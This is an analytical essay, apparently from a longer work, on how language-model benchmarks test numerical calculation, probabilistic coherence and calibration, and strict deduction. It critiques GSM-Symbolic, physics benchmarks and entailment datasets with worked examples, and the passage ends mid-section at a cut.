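A wrong answer on EQUATE doesn't show which skill the model lacked. In *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues tried to separate the skills by altering one feature of a statement at a time. Each model received a table of facts and had to classify a statement as entailed or contradicted by the table. One table describes the film *Hulk*, which came out on June 20, 2003, runs for 138 minutes, cost $137 million and took $245.4 million at the box office.

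| Skill | Statement about *Hulk* | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | It was released on 20-06-2003 | Entailed |
| Number format | It was released on 12-08-2009 | Contradicted |
| Approximation | It can be watched in about two hours | Entailed |
| Approximation | It has a length of about 150 minutes | Contradicted |
| Arithmetic | It brought in $108.4 million profit | Entailed |
| Arithmetic | It brought in $120.9 million profit | Contradicted |

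The arithmetic labels are clear, because 245.4 − 137 = 108.4, but the approximation labels are unclear. The film's 138 minutes are closer to 150 than to 120, so it is strange to accept "about two hours" and reject "about 150 minutes". Another example was meant to change only the format, but it turns the tennis player Rafael Nadal's prize money of $116,111,561 into "$116.111561e−6", which is about a hundredth of a cent. A model that read the number correctly and rejected it would have been marked wrong.

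The researchers tested ten models, some of them with two different prompts. The next table shows how accuracy changed from the original statements to the altered ones for three of the models. The prompts for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 included two worked examples, and the much smaller DeBERTa was trained on the task.

| Alteration | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number in words or digits | −1.8% | −0.5% | −1.4% |
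| Different number in words or digits | +4.1% | −37.8% | −37.3% |
| Approximation | −6.7% | 0.0% | −10.4% |
| Arithmetic | −25.0% | −60.3% | −67.7% |

Writing "two" instead of "2" barely changed these models' performance, but requiring them to calculate had a large effect. This fits the view that reading numbers and calculating with them are separate skills.

The size of the drops is less informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did 4.9% better on the arithmetic statements than on the originals, and FlanT5, another Google model, improved by 265%. These figures must be relative changes, since accuracy cannot rise by 265 percentage points. FlanT5 therefore got at most 27% of the original statements right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that does so badly probably favours one label, and its accuracy may jump because the altered statements more often have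 that label. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that the models often exploited quirks of the datasets.

### When the numbers are convenient

Arithmetic tests can also be narrow. AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers have often used as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that its writers therefore chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict accuracy with larger numbers. They also wrote in 2025 that language models struggle with large numbers, which was a reasonable description of many models at the time.

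As with SimpleQA Verified, a high score on a public arithmetic test may reflect training on its questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in GSM8K, whose problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 ways to get 5,000 new questions. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that understands the original should also solve the variants.

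GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of its problems. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. The next version adds a 25% discount on any bill above $10, which brings it to $18.

A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds remarks to problems that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

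The table gives the accuracy of five of the 25 models in 2024.

| | Original 100 (%) | New names and numbers (%) | One more condition (%) | Two more conditions (%) | Irrelevant remark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
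| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models of the time imitated solutions from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Their results support this unevenly. They wrote that every model did worse with new names and numbers, but in their results o1-mini did slightly better and GPT-4o did about the same. The full results also seem to contain a copying mistake, because for five pairs of models, the basic version and the version trained to follow instructions have identical averages and spreads on the new questions.

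### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

The original score is based on only 100 questions. At 88%, its margin of sampling error is about 6.4 points either way, which is more than the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the ICLR machine-learning conference's blog, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue that most of the declines may therefore be noise. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that the declines are not statistically significant under the post's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think someone who really understands a school problem will solve it every time, so variation between versions is evidence against understanding.

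Ivanova and colleagues reply that even someone who reasons perfectly can make arithmetic mistakes. They divide a word problem into choosing the operations and carrying them out, and count only the choice as reasoning. They also found that the new questions may need harder sums. One original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500. When they tested two small models on plain addition, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and as more digits had to be carried. From these results they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap equals most of the model's decline on the whole test, though it comes from one template. For Llama 3 8B the gap was only 0.8 points.

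Arithmetic errors don't fully explain the lower scores on the new questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the equations that Gemma 2 9B had written in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a solution has four equations and errors are independent, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but it fell by about 8. Some models' scores also varied when only the names in the questions changed, which doesn't make the arithmetic harder.

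In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the main test on 20 of the original open models, using a statistical method that treats variants of the same question as related. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions did generally contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant.

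Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the calculation. Large numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of them. The small model phi-2 also no longer did significantly worse on the variants, which suggests that its errors were mostly arithmetic. But larger numbers explained little of the decline in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, and that decline disappeared when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt. They could explain it only by patterns that the models had learned from training data. So the original conclusion may be right about a few of the models, but not about all 25.

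None of this concerns the irrelevant remarks, which had by far the largest effect. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun of that test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never public, so the rerun used 945 new ones with remarks written by Opus. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024, even for the newer models. GPT-5.5 then checked the remarks and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On the questions with those remarks, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

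Many of the rejected remarks are plainly ambiguous. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", and a sensible reader might well change the total. But the filter may also have made the test too easy, since a remark that one model is likely to use is also more likely to look relevant to another model and be rejected. Claude Opus as the judge would have passed 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the two judges agreed only modestly. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge.

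Some of the 2024 errors are also hard to blame on ambiguity. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, which were 10% lower last year, and the task is to work out what he should pay *now*. The model o1-preview subtracted the 10%. The rerun is good evidence that recent models handle clear cases at this level, but weaker evidence that the older models' mistakes were all reasonable.

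### Calculation in 2026

School problems are no longer a good test of what the best systems can calculate. Exact calculation with long numbers depends heavily on whether a model can use tools. A program can immediately calculate that 4,827 × 6,391 is 30,849,357. A model without tools writes the answer from the left, but the carries come from the right, so writing out the partial products first helps. There are few recent tests of the strongest models on plain multi-digit arithmetic. Older results show that small models became less reliable as numbers grew, but they don't show where the limit lies for a frontier model in late 2026.

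The nearest recent evidence comes from physics. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems based on theoretical physics research, compares answers to the same problems with and without tools. On the problems that extend published work, tools substantially reduced calculation errors, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. We would expect this if choosing operations and carrying them out are different skills, because a calculator helps only with carrying them out.

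Research-level calculation is now within reach of the best systems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. Each answer is a number, or a list of numbers, that is hard to guess. Five AI agents worked on the problems without hints, once with web search and once without.

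| Agent's model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra's answers cost about $2.30 per problem. It failed only one problem in that setting, a puzzle that required finding the equation that had produced a given curve, and no other agent solved it either.

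The second column shows how much the agents could do without looking anything up. It doesn't measure calculation without tools, because the agents could write and run programs in both conditions. The differences between the columns are small, and many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

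GPT-6 Astra's score looked lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts checked, they found subtle mistakes in their own work, and the model had been right in each case. Other physics tests have had this problem too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading benchmarks, and report that some evaluations were broken and the benchmarks were close to saturated.

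With 50 problems and one run per agent, 49 right answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%. The three-problem lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some material reached the companies that make the models. None of this changes the main result much, because even 90% would be a very high score on problems this hard.

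The test is also limited to what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist adapts a known technique to a new case. Somebody else has already found a worthwhile question and made it precise enough to have a numerical answer. Reaching the right number also requires less than writing a mathematical proof, where every step has to hold. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the best of 39 models correctly answered more than 95% of 75 problems in quantum field theory, but that models sometimes reached a correct answer by reasoning that didn't support it.

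Some errors by the weaker agents in TheoPhysEval were unrelated to arithmetic. One problem concerns a black hole in four dimensions, and the relevant paper treats a similar case in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both found the paper but used its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions, so even accurate arithmetic would have been applied to the wrong formulas.

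## Probabilistic judgement: graded entailment and Bayesian problems

BaRDa's inferences are less definite than arithmetic problems, which have one right answer. Premises entail a hypothesis if a person who accepted them would "reasonably conclude" it, but this definition sets no threshold for how likely the hypothesis has to be. Clark and colleagues give the example of inferring that plutonium is dangerous because it is radioactive and not fissile. Two people could agree that, given those premises, plutonium has an 80% chance of being dangerous, but choose different labels because one thinks 80% is enough for a reasonable conclusion and the other wants 95%. A yes/no item also can't distinguish a model that would put the chance at 55% from one that would put it at 99%.

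### Entailment on a scale from 0 to 100%

One solution is to ask people for the probability itself. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) did this for 61,597 sentence pairs from SNLI, a large dataset labelled with entailment, neutral and contradiction. Crowdworkers used a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. The slider allowed finer settings near 0 and 100%, where people are most sensitive to small differences. The gold label is the average of two or three answers.

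Pairs with the same SNLI label got very different ratings. The table shows five hypotheses for the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", all labelled neutral in SNLI.

| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

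The ratings averaged 93% for entailments, 42% for neutral pairs and 2% for contradictions, but every group had odd cases. For example, the claim that a celebrating wrestler is undefeated counts as a contradiction in SNLI, but the crowdworkers gave it a 50% chance of being true.

Chen and colleagues then trained BERT to predict the ratings. When they used about 55,500 graded pairs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings in the test set. When they used roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs, giving each pair the average rating for its label, the correlation was only 0.50. The model learned less about degrees of likelihood from nine times as many examples, as expected if the three labels discard much of that information.

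A version of BERT given only the hypothesis still reached 0.41. Some hypotheses are likely whatever the premise, so a high graded label doesn't show that the premise supports the hypothesis. Most people, for example, would put the chance that plutonium is dangerous near 100% before reading any premises. A graded test can therefore have a content effect too.

Chen and colleagues concluded that their best models approached human performance. On the development set, BERT's correlation with the gold ratings was 0.68 after both kinds of training, compared with 0.70 for a fresh set of human ratings. But the fresh ratings differed from the gold ones by about 28 percentage points (root mean square), so the human standard was not very high. BERT also made mistakes that few people would make, such as assigning a 72% chance that a race car sitting in the pits is going fast.

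### Disagreement as information

Dataset makers often treat disagreement between raters as noise and use the majority label. According to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected about 19,840 graded ratings from 50 raters per sentence pair, or about 400 pairs. They found that the disagreements were reproducible, unlike random errors. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that the pairs came from five popular datasets with high reported agreement, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the early entailment contests.

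*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that a stable split can arise in two ways. Suppose 60 out of 100 people accept the plutonium inference. All 100 may think the conclusion is moderately likely but disagree about whether that is enough to accept it. Or 60 may take "dangerous" to mean harmful if swallowed and 40 may take it to mean able to explode, and each person may be certain of the answer. With sliders, the ratings would cluster around one value in the first case and near both ends in the second. The average could be 60% in both cases, so Chen and colleagues' gold labels would not show the difference.

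BaRDa has only three raters per inference. If 60% of people would accept an inference, the majority of three randomly chosen raters accepts it with a probability of

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$$

In the other 35% of cases, the gold label is "bad". Keeping only unanimous items removes most contested inferences, but a few could remain and look as clear as the rest. Three raters would all agree on this one 28% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they would all reject it.

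*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) notes that models trained on majority labels tend to do better on pairs where raters agree. Part of that difference comes from the labels, because another group of raters would have reversed some of the labels on pairs where raters disagree.

### When a coherent reasoner fails the consistency test

Discarding probabilities also affects BaRDa's consistency score, which can penalise a coherent reasoner for rejecting a hypothesis after accepting the premises and the inference. A result from the work of the philosopher Ernest Adams shows when this can happen. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. If an inference is deductively valid, the uncertainty $u$ of its conclusion $C$ is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

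$$u(C) \le u(P_1) + u(P_2) + \dots + u(P_n)$$

In a valid inference, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false, which is no greater than the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

The table gives the lowest probability that a conclusion can have when every premise is equally likely.

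| Probability of each premise | Minimum with two premises | Minimum with ten premises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

A box holds ten balls: four large and red, three small and red, and three large and blue. A ball drawn at random has a 0.7 probability of being red, a 0.7 probability of being large, and a 0.4 probability of being both. A person who accepts any statement that is more likely than not will accept "the ball is red" and "the ball is large" but reject "the ball is large and red", while agreeing that it follows from the other two. Each answer is sensible, but BaRDa would count the set as inconsistent.

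BaRDa's looser standard of entailment makes this even easier. If two premises each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.6. If the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 when both are true, its overall probability could be as low as 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Philosophers know this problem from two paradoxes about belief. *Cut-off points for the rational believer* (Lissia, 2022) gives the two principles that lead to the lottery paradox. The Lockean thesis says that a person should believe a statement exactly when its probability reaches some threshold. Belief closure says that a rational person's beliefs include whatever follows logically from them. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. Someone with a threshold of 0.99 should therefore believe of every ticket that it will lose. By closure, they should also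 believe that all the tickets will lose, which is certainly false. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the paradox returns in a bigger lottery.

In the preface paradox, an author believes every statement in their book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 5%. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) uses this paradox and the lottery paradox to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence. Philosophers still disagree about which principle to give up.

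BaRDa's consistency score in effect assumes closure, and there is a good defence of that assumption. Adams and Levine point out that the lottery paradox depends on having many premises. BaRDa's inferences average only two, and most of the premises are elementary science, of which a well-informed model should be nearly certain. If it gives "metal conducts electricity" and "armor is made of metal" probabilities of 0.99, it has to give "armor conducts electricity" at least 0.98. Even if a model has a stricter threshold and says yes only above 95%, the conclusion of a valid inference from two premises it accepts is at least 90% likely, so a flat "no" would mislead the user.

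The defence works when the model is confident of the premises, but the yes/no answers don't show whether it was. A tester could separate real contradictions from coherent doubts by asking for probabilities and counting an error only when the conclusion's probability falls below Adams's minimum. Betz and Richardson (2023) took a similar approach in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, measuring how far the degrees of belief of models from T5, an older family of language models, broke the rules of logic and probability. The models were inconsistent overall at first, but gradually became more coherent with further training on texts they had generated.

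### A Bayes problem

Probabilistic reasoning often means revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 90% of those who have it, but also gives a positive result for 9% of those who don't. How likely is a person with a positive result to have the disease?

Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without it, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of about 98 people with a positive result are ill. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

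$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} \approx 0.09$$

A common mistake is to answer 90%, which is the probability of a positive result given the disease. The correct answer depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 10% of people had it, a positive result would mean a 53% chance of being ill.

The problem also shows that a premise can support a hypothesis in two senses, by making it more likely or by making it likely enough to accept. Chen and colleagues quote an older definition of probabilistic entailment by Glickman and colleagues (2005), which requires only the first. A positive test meets this definition because it raises the probability of illness from 1% to 9%, but nobody would reasonably conclude from the test alone that the person is ill. A yes/no entailment item would therefore have the label "no", and a model that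 gave the test no weight would get it right.

A model needs several abilities to handle problems like this in practice, and it can have some without the others:

- **Calculation:** Given the three percentages, the model works out that the answer is about 9%.
- **Coherence:** The model's separate answers fit together. If it gives a 9% chance that the person is ill, it also gives a 91% chance that they are not.
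- **Calibration:** Of all the people to whom the model gives a 9% chance, about 9% turn out to be ill.
- **Judgement from incomplete evidence:** The model makes a sensible estimate when nobody states the percentages, for example when it knows only that the disease is rare and the test is usually right.

### Calculating a stated probability

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, tested calculation with a dataset called BLInD. Each problem describes between two and ten events, and the probability of each event depends on at most one other. In one example, event G has a 40% chance of being true. Event P has a 22% chance if G is true and an 87% chance if G is false. The chance of P is then

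$$0.4 \times 0.22 + 0.6 \times 0.87 = 0.61$$

Every question requires information about all the events in the problem. The test set has 100 problems of each size, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the true probability. A margin of 0.05 gave almost the same scores, because wrong answers were usually far off.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with three methods, each with worked examples in the prompt.

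| Method | Two events (%) | Five events (%) | Ten events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out the steps | 78 | 25 | 7 |
| Writes the calculation in Python | 100 | 58 | 7 |
| Writes a ProbLog program | 99 | 100 | 96 |

GPT-4 understood the problems. It made no mistakes at any size when Nafar and colleagues asked it only to list the probabilities or to say which events depended on which. Arithmetic doesn't fully explain its errors either, because it still scored 7% on problems with ten events when Python did the multiplying and adding. With ProbLog, a programming language for probability problems, the model only has to restate the given probabilities and the question, and the software works out which calculations to do. GPT-4 therefore seems to have failed mostly at planning a long calculation.

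These are 2024 results for a model several generations old. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models in October 2026 on shorter problems that stated all the probabilities, and all seven solved them almost exactly. Small textbook problems no longer separate the models, but this experiment doesn't show how they would do with ten linked events.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

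To test coherence, a researcher can ask about related events separately and check whether the answers obey the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For events A and B, these two sums should both be zero:

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

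$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models all gave incoherent answers, in a pattern also found in people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like the first one, came out close to zero, while sums with more plus terms, like the second, came out too high. Within each family, the larger model was more coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths think this happens because judgements drift towards 50%. Suppose the chance of rain on a random day is 50%, the chance of cold without rain is 20%, and the chance of cold or rain is 70%. If a model moves each of these a fifth of the way towards 50%, it answers 50%, 26% and 66%. The second sum is then 0.10 instead of zero, although the distortions cancel in the first sum. Passing the first test alone doesn't establish coherence, because a model that answered 50% to every question would pass it perfectly.

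GPT-5 did much better on a similar test. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared it with 553 Americans who had judged how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states before the 2020 presidential election took place. For each person, the researchers gave GPT-5 a matching age, sex, education and home state, and asked it the same 78 questions.

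| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% of judgements | 18.8% of judgements |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% of judgements | 18.7% of judgements |
| Average error when the two candidates' chances in a state should total 100% | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

GPT-5's chances for the two candidates added up almost perfectly, which seeing its seven most recent answers may have helped it achieve. But it broke a basic rule of probability in nearly one in five of its judgements about combined events. Imannezhad and colleagues had asked for quick, intuitive estimates, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5 would do if told to check its answers.

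Potash's test is harder, because the model has to infer something that the text doesn't state. In one problem, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the only clue to which is which is how often their past reports were right. The correct probabilities for one of them, the Gazette, are:

- 25.8% that the Gazette is careful
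- 11.4% that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful
- 37.4% that the plant will close if the Gazette is careless

The overall chance of closure has to be the weighted average, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. It then compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the weighted average calculated from the model's other answers.

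The next table gives the average gap in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.8 is the difference between 50% and 69%. The last two columns cover the hardest problems, in which a claim has several linked parts. One version states every probability, and the other uses phrases such as "almost always correct".

| | All problems | Linked claims, numbers stated | Linked claims, in words |
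|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models did worse on the linked claims when the problem was stated in words.

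Some incoherence is only instability, meaning that a model's answers can change with the wording. To measure this, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but GLM's errors mostly varied with the wording, while more of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. The estimates of these persistent errors are imprecise because they rest on only 83 cases.

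This kind of test avoids the problem with BaRDa's consistency score, because a coherent reasoner always passes, however uncertain the premises. Like that score, though, it doesn't measure accuracy. A model that answered 50% to every question about the textile plant would be perfectly coherent but wrong. Potash therefore measured accuracy separately, and found that in every model the answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be right, but the gap is still a useful warning sign when nobody knows the correct answer.

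### Calibration needs outcomes

Coherent forecasts aren't necessarily calibrated, and even calibrated forecasts may not be useful. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other 50, five of which turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more informative. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.09.

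A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was right, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. Even 100 forecasts of 70% are a weak test. If the forecasts are right and the events are independent, the share that happen will usually be between 61% and 79%. A forecaster could therefore easily look well calibrated even if the events they give a 70% chance happen 78% of the time in the long run.

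The model must also not know the outcomes. The GPT-5 experiment couldn't measure calibration, since the election had taken place nearly five years before OpenAI released the model. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have simply repeated the result, because on average it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, where Biden won. But a good score might still have come from memory. Zhu and Griffiths asked about future events, such as whether one-third of new cars would be electric by 2025. They measured whether the answers were consistent with one another, not whether the forecasts came true.

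A forecasting benchmark therefore has to use questions that are still open when the models answer, and the answers can be scored only once the outcomes are known. BaRDa's statements can't replace such questions because they have fixed answers that a model may already have learned.

### Judging from incomplete evidence

Outside textbook problems, a model usually has to work out the probabilities from what it sees. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a simulated traveller who chooses between three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller never states their preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

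They compared the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 possible travellers as equally likely, then updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after every choice. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| | Accuracy after one round (%) | Accuracy after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
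| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. The comparison favours the Bayesian Assistant because its designers gave it the complete list of possible travellers, so its 81% is best read as an upper limit. People also scored far below that.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. Models that imitated an assistant who always knew the right flight reached 53–62% after five rounds. Those that imitated the Bayesian Assistant reached 68–76%, even though it often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The researchers had expected this, because the Bayesian Assistant's guesses show what a reasoner should conclude from the evidence so far. The benefits carried over to choosing hotels and shopping for real products. A low score on this task therefore didn't mean that a model of that size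 couldn't learn the skill.

Models' probabilistic judgement can worsen over longer interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in strategic games, changes in models' beliefs matched those required by Bayes' rule less closely as play went on.

The flight task scores choices, and a poor choice can come from a wrong probability or from using a right one badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two. Let $L$ be the expected cost of an action, calculated with the true probability. Let $a$ be the model's action, $a^*$ the best one, and $a_b$ the one that would be best if the model's stated probability were right. Then

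$$\underbrace{L(a) - L(a^*)}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{L(a_b) - L(a^*)}_{\text{from the belief}} + \underbrace{L(a) - L(a_b)}_{\text{from the choice}}$$

If treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm and failing to treat an ill one does 5, then for the person with a 9% chance of being ill, the expected harm is 0.91 with treatment and 0.45 without. A model that wrongly puts the chance at 90% should recommend treatment, so its belief adds a loss of 0.46. If it advises against treatment anyway, the choice term is −0.46 and the total loss is zero, so a test that marked only the recommendation would miss both errors.

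Sun and colleagues' own problems give a model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome. The model must give the probability of the outcome in a new case and, separately, choose an action under each of nine loss functions. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they could reason before answering. With five features, Gemini's and Claude's losses came mainly from wrong probabilities. By contrast, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the best action only 87–90% of the time even when the researchers gave it the probability.

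Some of the wrong probabilities may have been reasonable, because the data, like the premises about plutonium, supported more than one sensible estimate. In these problems, the true probability depends only on how many features are present, but the models had to infer this. If two of the five features are present, the table has 50 past cases with two features present, but only about five with the same two. A model that relied on those five would get a different answer. When Sun and colleagues rescored the models by the rule that it matters which features are present, the losses from belief fell.

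When Sun and colleagues trained models by rewarding accurate probabilities, the models did not necessarily make better decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved the models' decisions but not the accuracy of their probabilities.

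## Strict deduction: from reasonable inference to logical validity

A deductive inference is either valid or invalid, and even a far-fetched exception makes it invalid. Many inferences that people readily accept fail this standard. One is the example that Clark and colleagues labelled "yes" in BaRDa's prompt: animals must breathe to survive, and living things need water to live, so animals need water to live.

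First-order logic is a formal language for statements about all or some of the things in a group. Let $A(x)$ mean that x is an animal, $B(x)$ that x needs to breathe, $L(x)$ that x is a living thing and $W(x)$ that x needs water. The symbol $\forall x$ means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". The most direct translation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Premise 1:} && \forall x\,(A(x) \to B(x))\\
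&\text{Premise 2:} && \forall x\,(L(x) \to W(x))\\
&\text{Conclusion:} && \forall x\,(A(x) \to W(x))
\end{aligned}
$$

A single countermodel, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, is enough to show that this argument is invalid. One countermodel is a world that contains only Rex, an animal that needs to breathe but is not a living thing and doesn't need water. Premise 1 is true because the only animal needs to breathe. Premise 2 is true because this world has no living things, and so no living thing that can do without water. The conclusion is false because Rex is an animal that doesn't need water.

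No real animal is like Rex, but in first-order logic the words are only labels, and neither premise connects "animal" with "living thing". Adding the premise that animals are living things, $\forall x\,(A(x) \to L(x))$, rules Rex out and makes the inference valid. The conclusion then follows without the premise about breathing.

The same prompt has an example labeled "no", in which vegetables are plants and cabbages are plants, so cabbages are vegetables. A world with one cabbage that is a plant but not a vegetable is a countermodel. Both inferences are therefore invalid by the strict standard, and they differ only in which added premise would make them valid. The animals inference needs one uncontroversial fact, while the cabbage inference needs either a falsehood (that all plants are vegetables) or the conclusion itself.

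### Filling gaps with background knowledge

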